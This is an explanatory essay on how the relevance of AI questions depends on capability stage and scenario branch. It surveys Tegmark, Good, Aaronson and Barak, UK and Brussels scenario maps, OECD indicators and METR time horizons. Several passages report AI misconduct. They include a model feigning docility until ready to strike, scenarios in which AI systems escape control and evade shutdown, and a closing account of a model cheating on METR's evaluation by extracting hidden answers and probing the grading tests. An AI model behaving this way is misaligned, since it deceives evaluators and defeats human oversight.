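# Which questions about advanced AI matter at each stage of its progress

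## What does it mean that the questions depend on how far AI goes?

Questions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) matter in very different circumstances. Existing systems already raise the question of whether a bank must explain why its software refused a mortgage. The question of who would control a machine far cleverer than any person arises only if engineers manage to build one, and they may not. A map of AI futures sorts such questions by how capable AI has become when somebody needs the answer, and by which of several possible courses events have taken.

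The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) drew one of these maps for general readers in *Life 3.0*, as a branching figure in the first chapter. He writes in the caption that whether a question about AI is interesting depends on how advanced the technology becomes and "which branch our future takes".

In the text beside the figure, Tegmark takes the questions roughly in order of capability. People already have to decide whether to start an AI arms race and work out how to make AI systems reliable. If AI's economic impact keeps growing, they also have to modernize their laws and decide what careers to recommend to children, since machines may soon do some of the available jobs. If progress continues to human level, they must ask how to make sure the result is beneficial, and whether they can or should create a society that flourishes without jobs. They must also ask whether an intelligence explosion,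 or slow and steady growth, could carry AI far beyond people. If AI gets that far, the next questions are who is in charge (humans, AI or cyborgs, which are hybrids of human and machine), whether they treat humans well, and, if machines replace humans, whether the humans see them as conquerors or as worthy descendants. Tegmark works through twelve such outcomes. The last questions concern how far life could spread through the cosmos billions of years from now. He thinks firmer conclusions are possible there than for the nearer future, because the laws of physics set the limits.

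Nearly every step in this sequence is conditional. Tegmark reports that AI researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico gave 2055 as their median date for an even chance of human-level AI, though some guessed hundreds of years or more. He forecasts no date himself and says that, with experts so far apart, nobody knows. The book predates ChatGPT, and Johnson (2026), who reviewed it on his blog for a book club, found it a bit dated but its core questions still highly relevant.

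### The words for the stages

Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, and the names of the stages follow from that definition. Narrow AI can accomplish only a limited set of goals, such as playing chess or driving a car. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have beaten a four-year-old at tic-tac-toe. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do any cognitive task at least as well as people. Superintelligence is general intelligence far beyond human level. An intelligence explosion is one route between stages, in which AI improves AI so fast that it soon reaches superintelligence.

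Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers or users intend. Tegmark uses the narrower term "friendly AI" only for a superintelligence whose goals are aligned with humanity's. "Alignment" is useful as a broader term because it also applies to a modest program that does something its owner never intended.

Tegmark's definition of intelligence does not quite allow "how far AI goes" to be measured along a single line. He counts one system as more intelligent than another if it is at least as good at every goal and strictly better at one or more. This is a partial order, and it leaves many pairs unranked. Tegmark sees no sensible answer to whether a program that plays only chess is more intelligent than one that plays only Go. A pocket calculator and a child can't be ranked either, since the calculator is better at arithmetic and the child at almost everything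 else. Human-level AI and superintelligence are the stages at which AI can be clearly compared with people. Before reaching them, a real system could spend a long time ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, and "has AI reached human level?" would then have no clear answer.

Scientists were thinking about the far end of this sequence before computers could do much more than play draughts. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, who should at some stage expect them to take control. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British mathematician Irving John Good expected an "explosive development in science" once people could teach a machine its own construction and ask it to design a better one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. His *Speculations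 Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the best-known version of the argument. It imagines a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Such a machine could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, has chapters on the paths to superintelligence, the speed of an explosion and the "decisive strategic advantage" that might go to whoever got there first. The Oxford Martin School's page on *Superintelligence* (2014) explains the core of his argument with an analogy. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the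 fate of humans could come to depend on the machine in the same way.

### What a stage adds and a branch takes away

The two halves of Tegmark's caption describe two kinds of dependence. A stage is how capable AI is at a given time, and reaching a higher stage can make a question matter that didn't before. A branch is one of several courses events could take from a given point, and it can make a question irrelevant even though AI is just as capable.

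More capable AI can raise new questions as well as bigger versions of the old ones. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) starts with algorithms for a single domain, moves on to AGI, and finishes with machines more intelligent than humans. The step to AGI changes what it takes to call a machine safe. An engineer who builds a nuclear reactor lists the possible failures, such as a faulty valve or an overheating core, and designs the reactor so that none of them ends in catastrophe. This method is already hard to apply to the chess computer Deep Blue, because its programmers could not predict its moves. If they had chosen the moves themselves, it would have played no better than they did. They could trust only that its moves would tend towards a won game, though the consequences were confined to the chessboard. A general system acts in settings that neither its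 designers nor its users foresaw, so nobody can list the failures in advance. Somebody instead has to verify what the system is trying to do, a question that doesn't arise for a simple machine like a toaster.

Questions tend to accumulate as AI advances, because the older ones still matter when new ones arise. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark, then the institute's president, called reliable computers a stepping stone to the harder problems. Someone who cannot build a laptop that does what its owner wants has little reason to feel confident about a superintelligent machine.

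Branches work differently, and Good supplied an early example without meaning to. He wanted there to be only one of his future oracles, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Compare a world with one such machine and a world in which America and Russia have each built their own, equally capable. How to keep the machines from fighting is urgent in the world with two and does not come up in the world with one. (Good was cheerful even about two. He supposed that they would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to join into a single machine.)

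The division is a rule of thumb, with exceptions in both directions. A higher stage can make a question irrelevant. Once machines do all the work, for example, nobody needs advice on which careers will last. A branch can also determine which stages are ever reached. Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. In that case, machines would be fantastically useful for retrieving information and would write uninspired music and poetry, but the main hope of explosive progress would be "specially bred men and women". The control of ultraintelligent machines would then no longer be a concern, and the most pressing question would be the ethics of breeding people for genius, which hardly anyone now connects with AI.

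### When a question matters

A question matters in a branch if its answer would change what someone should do there. This test is stricter than asking whether the question is interesting. Applying it means taking a decision that some person or institution faces in that branch and comparing the best choice under each possible answer. If the best choice is always the same, the question does not matter to that decision. Decision theorists likewise assign no value to information that could not change the choice of the person deciding.

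One question about present-day AI is whether anyone can find out why an algorithm makes the decisions it does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm isn't told the applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and in a test with ten equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones.

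The answer depends partly on how the bank built the system. If it used a decision tree, which people can read step by step, an auditor may discover that the algorithm is using the addresses of applicants who were born or used to live in very poor areas. The bank can then remove the addresses. If it used a complicated neural network, finding the reason may be close to impossible, and a regulator would have grounds to judge the system by its results alone or to keep such systems out of lending. The question matters because different answers lead to different decisions. It also matters on most of the courses AI could take. As long as software decides who gets a loan, the bank and the court face the question whether AI never improves again or reaches human level in a few years. It stops mattering only in unusual cases, for example if a legislature bans automated lending.

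The distant question is whose goals a superintelligence should serve. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Tegmark asks whether they should be Donald Trump's, Hillary Clinton's or those of ISIS, and observes that there is no consensus on Earth about it. If AI stalls well below human level, no machine can impose anybody's goals on the world, and no large decision depends on the answer. People would still have to ask whose values an ordinary chatbot should reflect, but much less depends on that. If developers build a superintelligence and know how to align it, the answer determines what goals they give it and who gets a say in them, and few questions could matter more. If they build an equally powerful machine without knowing how to align it, they can't act on the answer, even if they all agree on it. Whether the question matters therefore depends on whether developers can align a superintelligence,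 as well as on whether they build one.

That result is limited because the people in these examples know which branch they are on, and people today do not. A question can matter to someone who funds research now even if the developers who would use the answer are decades off, since some problems take that long to solve. Tegmark defends early work on AI safety in this way and compares it to home insurance, where a modest premium makes sense as long as the chance of a fire is not negligible. The test still applies, but the funder is now deciding how to prepare and has to weigh each branch by how likely it is.

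Whether a question matters also depends on who is deciding. Tegmark calls consciousness irrelevant to the risk from AI, because a pedestrian hit by a driverless car is harmed just the same whether or not the car has experiences. But in the Future of Life Institute interview, he wants to know whether a helper robot feels anything, because a robot that does would be in a very different ethical position. These judgements are compatible. The pedestrian should get out of the way in either case, whereas the robot's owner may have to treat it differently if it has feelings.

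The questions about the cosmos are the hardest cases for the test. We may be able to establish from physics how far life could spread more firmly than anyone can predict the future of jobs, but it is hard to name a minister or an engineer who should act differently this year because of the answer. Tegmark would probably disagree. He argues in the same interview that the prospect of life flourishing for billions of years could unite people around a bigger goal, and that going extinct through poor planning would be a failure of responsibility. If the size of the possible future changes how much caution is justified now, these questions matter. But learning how many galaxies are within reach wouldn't change what someone should do if they already put preventing extinction above almost everything else.

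Two people can share the same values and apply the same test, yet prioritize different questions because they expect the later stages of AI at different times. Tegmark, who knew the AI researcher Andrew Ng's views first-hand, writes that Ng cares about AI safety but puts short-term problems first because he expects advanced AI later than others do. People who had read only Ng's well-known remark about overpopulation on Mars could think he did not care. Evidence about how fast AI is advancing might resolve such disagreements over priorities, but arguing about ethics will not.

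## How is a map of AI futures made?

People who map the future of AI can start from the endings, asking how things might turn out and arranging the answers as a tree. They can also start from the causes, listing the factors that nobody can predict and working out which combinations could occur together. Both methods produce a handful of scenarios, which are coherent descriptions of possible futures, intended for planning rather than prediction.

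### A tree of outcomes

In the 2023 blog post *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak use three questions to distinguish five worlds. They first ask whether AI fizzles. If it doesn't, they ask whether civilization will recognizably continue and, in either case, whether the result is good or bad.

- AI-Fizzle: AI soon runs out of steam. The cost of data and computing might rise so steeply with performance that people remain the better choice for most jobs. The comparison is with nuclear power, whose early promise went mostly unrealized.
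- Futurama (civilization continues, and the result is good): AI causes a revolution on the scale of the industrial one. It does many of the tasks of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, but people still use it as a tool, and most of the harm comes from human negligence or malice.
- AI-Dystopia (civilization continues, and the result is bad): The technology is similar, but governments and companies use it for surveillance, and a tiny elite gets rich while huge numbers of people lose their jobs. Rulers no longer depend on humans who might refuse an order.
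- Singularia (civilization as we know it ends, and the result is good): AI improves itself without needing human data or hardware, and it looks after people like a benevolent god.
- Paperclipalypse (civilization ends, and the result is bad): Equally powerful AI is hostile or indifferent to people, and they go extinct. The name refers to an imaginary machine that cares only about making paperclips.

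Aaronson and Barak borrowed the format from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five possible worlds in the theory of computation. His worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures that exclude one another, so people have always lived in one of them without knowing which. The future of AI also depends on discoveries, laws and social choices, so Aaronson and Barak describe their worlds as extreme cases and accept that reality could mix them or fit none of them. Humanity could also move from one world to another. Aaronson told a reader that the worlds are points on a continuum, and that a sufficiently extreme Futurama is effectively Singularia.

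There is also no neutral way to decide whether the result is good or bad. Aaronson and Barak concede that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked in a comment on the post where a world in which everyone becomes a cyborg would fit, Aaronson replied that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards life as a cyborg as heaven, hell or neither.

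Daniel Paleka made a more damaging objection in a comment on Aaronson and Barak's post. He argued that they had sorted outcomes rather than the worlds that produce them. Two worlds might differ in a single decision by a single person and still end up in different categories, so the categories don't help anyone decide what to do. In Paperclipalypse, for example, AI systems may pretend to be docile tools until they are ready to strike. Until then, everything looks like Futurama, and a minister could not tell which of the two worlds she was living in.

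Aaronson and Barak partly answer this by discussing what each world would mean for regulation. Regulation isn't very important in AI-Fizzle and would be unnecessary in Singularia. In Futurama, they want antitrust and open-science rules to stop a few companies or governments from gaining too much power, because that could turn Futurama into AI-Dystopia. Governments can influence this cause, but none of the three questions in the tree is about it. The tree is more useful for locating disagreements. Another commenter noticed that some people who work on AI risk worry about Futurama turning into AI-Dystopia, while others worry about getting Paperclipalypse instead of Singularia, which may be why they agree on so little.

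Aaronson and Barak's advice on Paperclipalypse is more debatable. They think that ordinary regulation would delay the catastrophe by a few years at most, and that perhaps only a worldwide ban with military enforcement could prevent it. They suggest concentrating on the other worlds, however likely this one is. That makes sense if nothing would help, because answering questions about this world then wouldn't change what anyone should do. A reader who thinks that a ban or a better method of alignment could work would start with Paperclipalypse on the same tree.

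### Combining uncertainties

Researchers who start from the causes can use general morphological analysis. They list the possible values of each important factor, form every combination, and remove the inconsistent ones. The British government's foresight team did this in 2023 with more than 70 experts. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (Government Office for Science, 2025) gives the fullest account.

The Government Office for Science started with a list of 27 uncertainties, including levels of investment, the interpretability of models and the amount of conflict in the world. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. An uncertainty is critical if it matters greatly and its outcome is very uncertain. Every scenario also includes, as background, the developments that experts considered fairly certain, such as further improvement in the best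 models over the next few years.

The Government Office for Science then gave each critical uncertainty an axis with two plausible but extreme ends. At the low end of the capability axis, AI improves gradually and responds to requests under human oversight. At the high end, an early form of AGI acts without human input, improves itself and can set its own goals. The office admits that using only two ends is an "unrealistically binary simplification", but it keeps the number of combinations manageable. Five axes with two ends each give 32 combinations.

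To reduce the 32 combinations, the team compared each end of each axis with both ends of every other axis, 40 pairs in all, and eliminated combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent. This left 13. Experts voted on these to help choose five that were diverse and interesting. The Government Office for Science then wrote a story for each, adding the detail that the two-ended axes had left out.

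The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, used the same method with nine yes-or-no factors and published some of its reasons for discarding combinations. Three of these factors are enough to show how the elimination works. "Automated research" means that AI agents can at least triple the speed of the whole AI research and development process. "Race" means that the American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. "Scalable alignment" means that someone knows how to align AI systems even when they are too capable for people to judge their work.

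| Automated research | Race | Scalable alignment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Drop: alignment of this kind is less critical for weaker AI |
| No | No | Yes | Keep |
| No | Yes | No | Drop: a race is unlikely without automated research |
| No | Yes | Yes | Drop: a race is unlikely without automated research |
| Yes | No | No | Keep |
| Yes | No | Yes | Keep |
| Yes | Yes | No | Keep |
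| Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep |

The Centre for Future Generations rules out a race without automated research because it doubts that governments would make AI such a high security priority without the exponential gains that automated research could bring. This rule removes two of the eight combinations. Any rule against one pair of values removes a quarter of the total, however many yes-or-no factors there are. The Centre's nine factors give 512 combinations, so the rule removes 128 of them.

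The Centre for Future Generations dropped the top row of the table, a world with neither automated research nor scalable alignment, for a different reason. Such a world is coherent, and fairly describes 2023, but scalable alignment is a less critical concern when AI is weaker. This is close to the test for whether a question matters: if the answer would change little, a map doesn't need two scenarios that differ only in that answer. The Centre also left out futures with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse. It did not consider them unlikely, but thought that futures with misuse were more relevant to policy. A future's absence from a map is therefore weak evidence that it can't happen.

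Checking pairs does not catch every contradiction. The Centre for Future Generations assumes that three conditions cannot all be true, although any two can: one developer is at least a year ahead of all the others, America's best developer is less than a year ahead of China's, and there is no international agreement on AI safety. Without an agreement, the front-runner is presumably an American company, so a year's lead over everybody would include a year's lead over China. With an agreement, it could be an international consortium. A Chinese company that was a year ahead would arguably avoid the contradiction, so the rule depends on a guess about who leads.

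### The British scenarios of 2026

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps the method but has six axes. Labour displacement, previously part of the use axis, now has its own, because how widely people use AI is a separate question from whether it displaces workers. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every axis. The scores are relative to what is plausible by 2030, so even a 1 on capability means AI substantially more capable than in 2026.

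| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score isn't always good news. A 5 on security means that AI systems act as intended and stay under human control, whereas a 5 on displacement means that they replace large numbers of workers. Access covers both who develops the best AI and who can use it. At 1, a few companies and countries have a monopoly, and at 5, many compete and everyone can afford the best systems. (An annex to the Government Office for Science report gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, but the scenario itself has a 3.)

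The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have the same level of AI capability, which the Government Office for Science describes in almost the same words. In both, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. It writes nearly all code and works as well as a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks, but it struggles with open-ended ones and rarely has an original insight.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier pose very different problems for a government. In Slow Burn, defenders generally keep pace with attackers, and the jobs that disappear are mostly junior ones. Public opposition, legal liability and unreliable systems limit how much organizations let AI do, so it adds little to economic growth. A government would want to know whether to remove some of those obstacles. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the proprietary ones. Criminals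 and hostile states can remove their safeguards, attacks generally outpace defences, and some AI systems have escaped their operators' control and evaded shutdown. The government has to decide how to protect hospitals and power stations from software it cannot recall. Making a few large companies responsible for safety would achieve much less than in Slow Burn, because those companies no longer control who uses the technology.

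Two scenarios further up the scale, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, also share a level of capability. In both, AI can automate most of the work of a remote employee. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, firms use AI mainly to produce more, and unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate whole roles, unemployment reaches recession levels, and much of the profit goes abroad. In the Government Office for Science's 2023 set, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" both scored 5 on capability, the top of the axis, but 5 and 1 on access, 1 and 4 on safety, and 2 and 5 on use.

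Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, but their scores on the other five axes differ by a total of 9 points. On those five axes, Slow Burn is only 7 points from Augmented Growth, in which AI is much more capable. Transformation Economy has the same capability score as Augmented Growth but is 10 points from it on the other axes, and only 6 from Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually everything. None of these four scenarios is closest to the one that shares its capability score. Knowing how capable AI has become is therefore not enough to decide which questions a government should work on.

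The sums are crude, because a point of security may not be worth a point of access. A more serious problem is that the Government Office for Science wanted contrasting scenarios, and the experts who chose the original five were looking for diversity, so some contrast at each level of capability was almost certain to appear. The table is good evidence that informed people find both versions of slow progress plausible. It doesn't show how strongly capability and the other factors are correlated in reality, and they may be more closely linked than they appear in the table.

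The Government Office for Science may have linked capability and adoption too closely. In all three scenarios with a capability score of 3 or more, adoption scores at least 4. The Office generally assumes that better AI leads to more use, but it acknowledges that laws, culture or restricted access could keep use low even if AI is very capable. The 2023 set included roughly this scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, but the Office has since merged it into Take-Off.

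When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it treated advanced AI as a given and asked how the health system would deploy and govern it, and who would capture the value. According to the Government Office for Science, the department used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. This is a reasonable way to focus on what health officials can influence, but a hospital plan that works only if AI keeps improving could succeed in all three and still fail in Slow Burn, which the department left out.

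### Why British policy is missing

The scenarios in both sets are meant to exclude new UK government policies. The Government Office for Science calls them "policy off". A department testing a proposed law needs to know what would happen without it. If ministers in the scenario had already regulated AI, the department couldn't separate the effects of the proposed law from those of the earlier regulation.

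Leaving out government action makes the scenarios gloomier than the futures people might reasonably expect. Most of the experts consulted in 2023 thought that good outcomes would require such action, so the Government Office for Science deliberately included no largely benign scenario. It admits, however, that it is implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Officials who want a good future to aim for have to describe one themselves and work backwards from it to the present, an exercise known as backcasting.

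Leaving out policy also removes some ways events could change course. For instance, public anger about lost jobs might lead Parliament to restrict automation, which would change the scores for adoption and displacement. The Government Office for Science recognizes that trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it led to significant government intervention, but the scenarios exclude such intervention. Protests against AI therefore take place in Transformation Economy and Take-Off without a British government response.

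The rule is also hard to follow. In 2026, the Government Office for Science added a scenario called Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Security is high in it partly because allies, including the Five Eyes nations, have agreed on shared safety standards. The United Kingdom belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, so the most favorable of the five futures seems to depend on a policy that Britain helped to make.

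### Ten endings from Brussels

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios, each with two endings. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate a market for capable AI agents. In Diplomacy, dangerous incidents push governments to cooperate. Arms Race leads either to war or to a lasting standoff between several powers. In Take-off, AI becomes superintelligent. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop it.

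The Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations cut 25 factors to the nine it combined, preferring those that did not depend on one another. It dropped job losses because they largely result from how autonomous AI becomes. The British team gave job losses their own axis. In the two scenarios where AI can do a remote employee's work, AI is equally autonomous at the start but workers fare differently, which suggests why. The British map is more useful for studying employment, and the Centre's map is more useful for studying the rivalry between the United States and China.

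The endings form a tree again, but this time it branches at events instead of outcomes. In Plateau, an imaginary company called FrontierAI bets in early 2027 on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending, the result is disappointing, AI stocks crash, and cheap, practical AI spreads at a pace that people can cope with. In the other, the run succeeds. A rival then releases a similar model for anyone to download, a group of researchers breaks its safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm small companies and local governments. Paleka's complaint about outcomes applies much less here, because officials could watch for the training run and try to intervene before the release. To branch at events, the Centre for Future Generations had to add detail, and every extra detail makes the exact story less likely.

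These two endings look a lot like Slow Burn and Open Frontier. The resemblance mostly shows that people in the same field find the same scenarios worth describing, not that slow progress really divides in this way. The teams were not independent, since Hamish Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the risks of AI, are listed as advisers to both the Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations. Neither organization estimates how likely its scenarios are.

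The Diplomacy scenario has no close British counterpart, because governments in it are free to act. The United States and Britain lead the first efforts to set safety norms, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides technical leadership. In the better ending, a worldwide licensing system makes AI safe and widely beneficial but lets a few licensed firms dominate the market. Letting governments act allows the Centre for Future Generations to describe a fairly good future and its possible drawbacks. However, a British official could not use the scenario to test cleanly whether to join such a system, because in it Britain has already helped to build one.

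## How can we tell which stage AI has reached?

The British and Brussels scenarios are useful only to someone who knows how capable today's AI is. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing AI with percentiles of skilled adults, by scoring separate abilities, and by timing how long people take to do tasks that AI can complete. The results often conflict, and one benchmark produced two very different scores for the same model on the same day.

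### From a grid to a set of scores

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed replacing the yes-or-no question about AGI with a grid of performance and generality. Performance rises from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile) and "virtuoso" (the 99th) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). A system counts as general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper classed the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging. It listed no system as competent AGI.

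The grid gives a general system a single level, the one it reaches on most tasks. That level wouldn't show that a model programs better than nearly every professional but forgets everything it learned last week. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides general intelligence into ten cognitive abilities of equal weight and compares AI with a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% in total, and its successor GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, so its total doesn't mean that it was halfway to human level at everything.

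The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, gives AI a separate score on each of nine indicators, from 1 to 5, where 5 is human level. It wanted indicators that policymakers could understand and that covered every critical aspect of AI. The nine include metacognition, the ability to evaluate one's own reasoning and know what one doesn't know, and robotic intelligence, the ability to act independently in a natural environment. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on each indicator.

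### Four classes of progress

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), uses these indicators to describe four classes of progress. The Government Office for Science, which Hobbs also advised, sorts its scenarios similarly, by whether progress has slowed, continued or accelerated sharply.

In Progress Stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, much as passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960. In Progress Slows, AI completes well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days, but the easy gains have run out, as they did for antibiotics after the 1960s. In Progress Continues, AI improves steadily, as computer chips did under Moore's law, and carries out many professional tasks that would take a person a month, if the work is entirely digital. In Progress Accelerates, AI matches or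 surpasses people at most or all cognitive abilities, partly because AI helps develop better AI.

Hobbs and colleagues also estimate the length of task that AI will complete more than half the time in mid-2030, measured by how long a human expert would take. Their estimates cover seven kinds of work, including these three.

| Class | Software engineering | Using a computer | Driving without help |
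|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4 hours | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Slows | 2 days | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Continues | 24 days | Over a month | 1 day |
| Accelerates | Over a month | Over a month | 1 day |

Each day in this table means 24 hours of work, because Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes. Two days of software engineering is therefore more than a full working week, and 24 days is over three months in an ordinary job.

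The estimates extend trends from 2025. For software tasks, the starting length was 137 minutes, and it had been doubling every seven months. In Progress Continues, that pace holds, while in Progress Stalls there is only one more doubling. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in Progress Accelerates, each takes 10% less time. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. With a 30% reduction, the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027, and with a 3% reduction it would arrive in 2034. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four classes, and their evidence ends in October 2025.

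### Why a stage is a set of scores

Each class has a hypothetical score for each of the nine indicators, and two variants in which some abilities advance faster or slower than expected. The last two columns of this table show the variants of Progress Continues.

| Ability | Late 2024 and Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Forgetful AI | Digital-Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
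| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Forgetful AI can plan a long task, check its own work and produce useful creative ideas. It tends to fail when a task requires it to remember something that wasn't in its training data. Its nine scores add up to 30, an average of 3.3, which would seem to place it between Progress Slows and Progress Continues. Digital-Only AI has the same total, but it learns and solves problems better than Forgetful AI and is worse at seeing and handling objects.

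An employer could not treat Digital-Only AI and Forgetful AI as equals. Digital-Only AI might take over the work of an insurance office, where it can learn each client's history, but be useless in a warehouse. Forgetful AI would be more help in the warehouse, but in the office it might have to be told about the same clients every morning. Neither is more intelligent by Tegmark's definition, since each is better at something. Forgetful AI can't even be ranked above Progress Slows, because its social skills are worse.

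Even nine scores hide some unevenness. The best systems of late 2024 scored 3 for knowledge, learning and memory because they were excellent at retrieving information but could hardly learn anything after their training.

The other variants are smaller adjustments, except for the last two:

- AI as a Narrow Tool (variant A) is Progress Stalls with problem solving at 3, mostly in fields such as coding and mathematics.
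- Simple AI Agents (B) is Progress Stalls with metacognition at 3, enough to run simple errands on a computer.
- Simple Robots (C) is Progress Slows with both physical abilities at 3.
- Socially-Limited AI (D) is Progress Slows with social interaction at 2.
- Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI are variants E and F.
- AGI (G) has a 5 on all nine indicators, including the physical ones.
- Superintelligence (H) exceeds 5 on the first seven and has a 5 on the two physical ones.

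Variant G is stricter than Tegmark's definition of AGI, which covers only cognitive tasks. If a system reasoned like a person in every respect but couldn't load a dishwasher, it would count as AGI under Tegmark's definition but not under the OECD's indicators.

### How to measure a time horizon

The task lengths in Hobbs and colleagues' scenarios come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a time horizon is not the time an AI system can work on its own.

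METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays professionals to do the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI model attempt each task six times. The model usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

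The curve has a simple formula. If *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls off, then the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, which makes *b* about 0.83. (Hobbs and colleagues give 217 minutes at one point, probably a slip for 2 hours 17 minutes.) The formula then gives GPT-5 a 26% chance at a task that takes a person eight hours, and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and depend heavily on the method, but the figure illustrates that a 50% horizon of two hours is weak evidence of how well a model can do work that must nearly always be right.

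A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. But multiplying the human time by the same factor doesn't always raise the difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it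 from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, so a steady line on METR's chart can hide changes in the underlying rate of progress.

### When the model outgrows the test

Fitting a curve of this kind requires failures as well as successes. Once a model completes nearly all the long tasks, METR can't tell where its success rate would drop to 50%. This happened with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The true horizon could be 20 hours or 200, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

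The next problem was cheating. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. The model's measured performance depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

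| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
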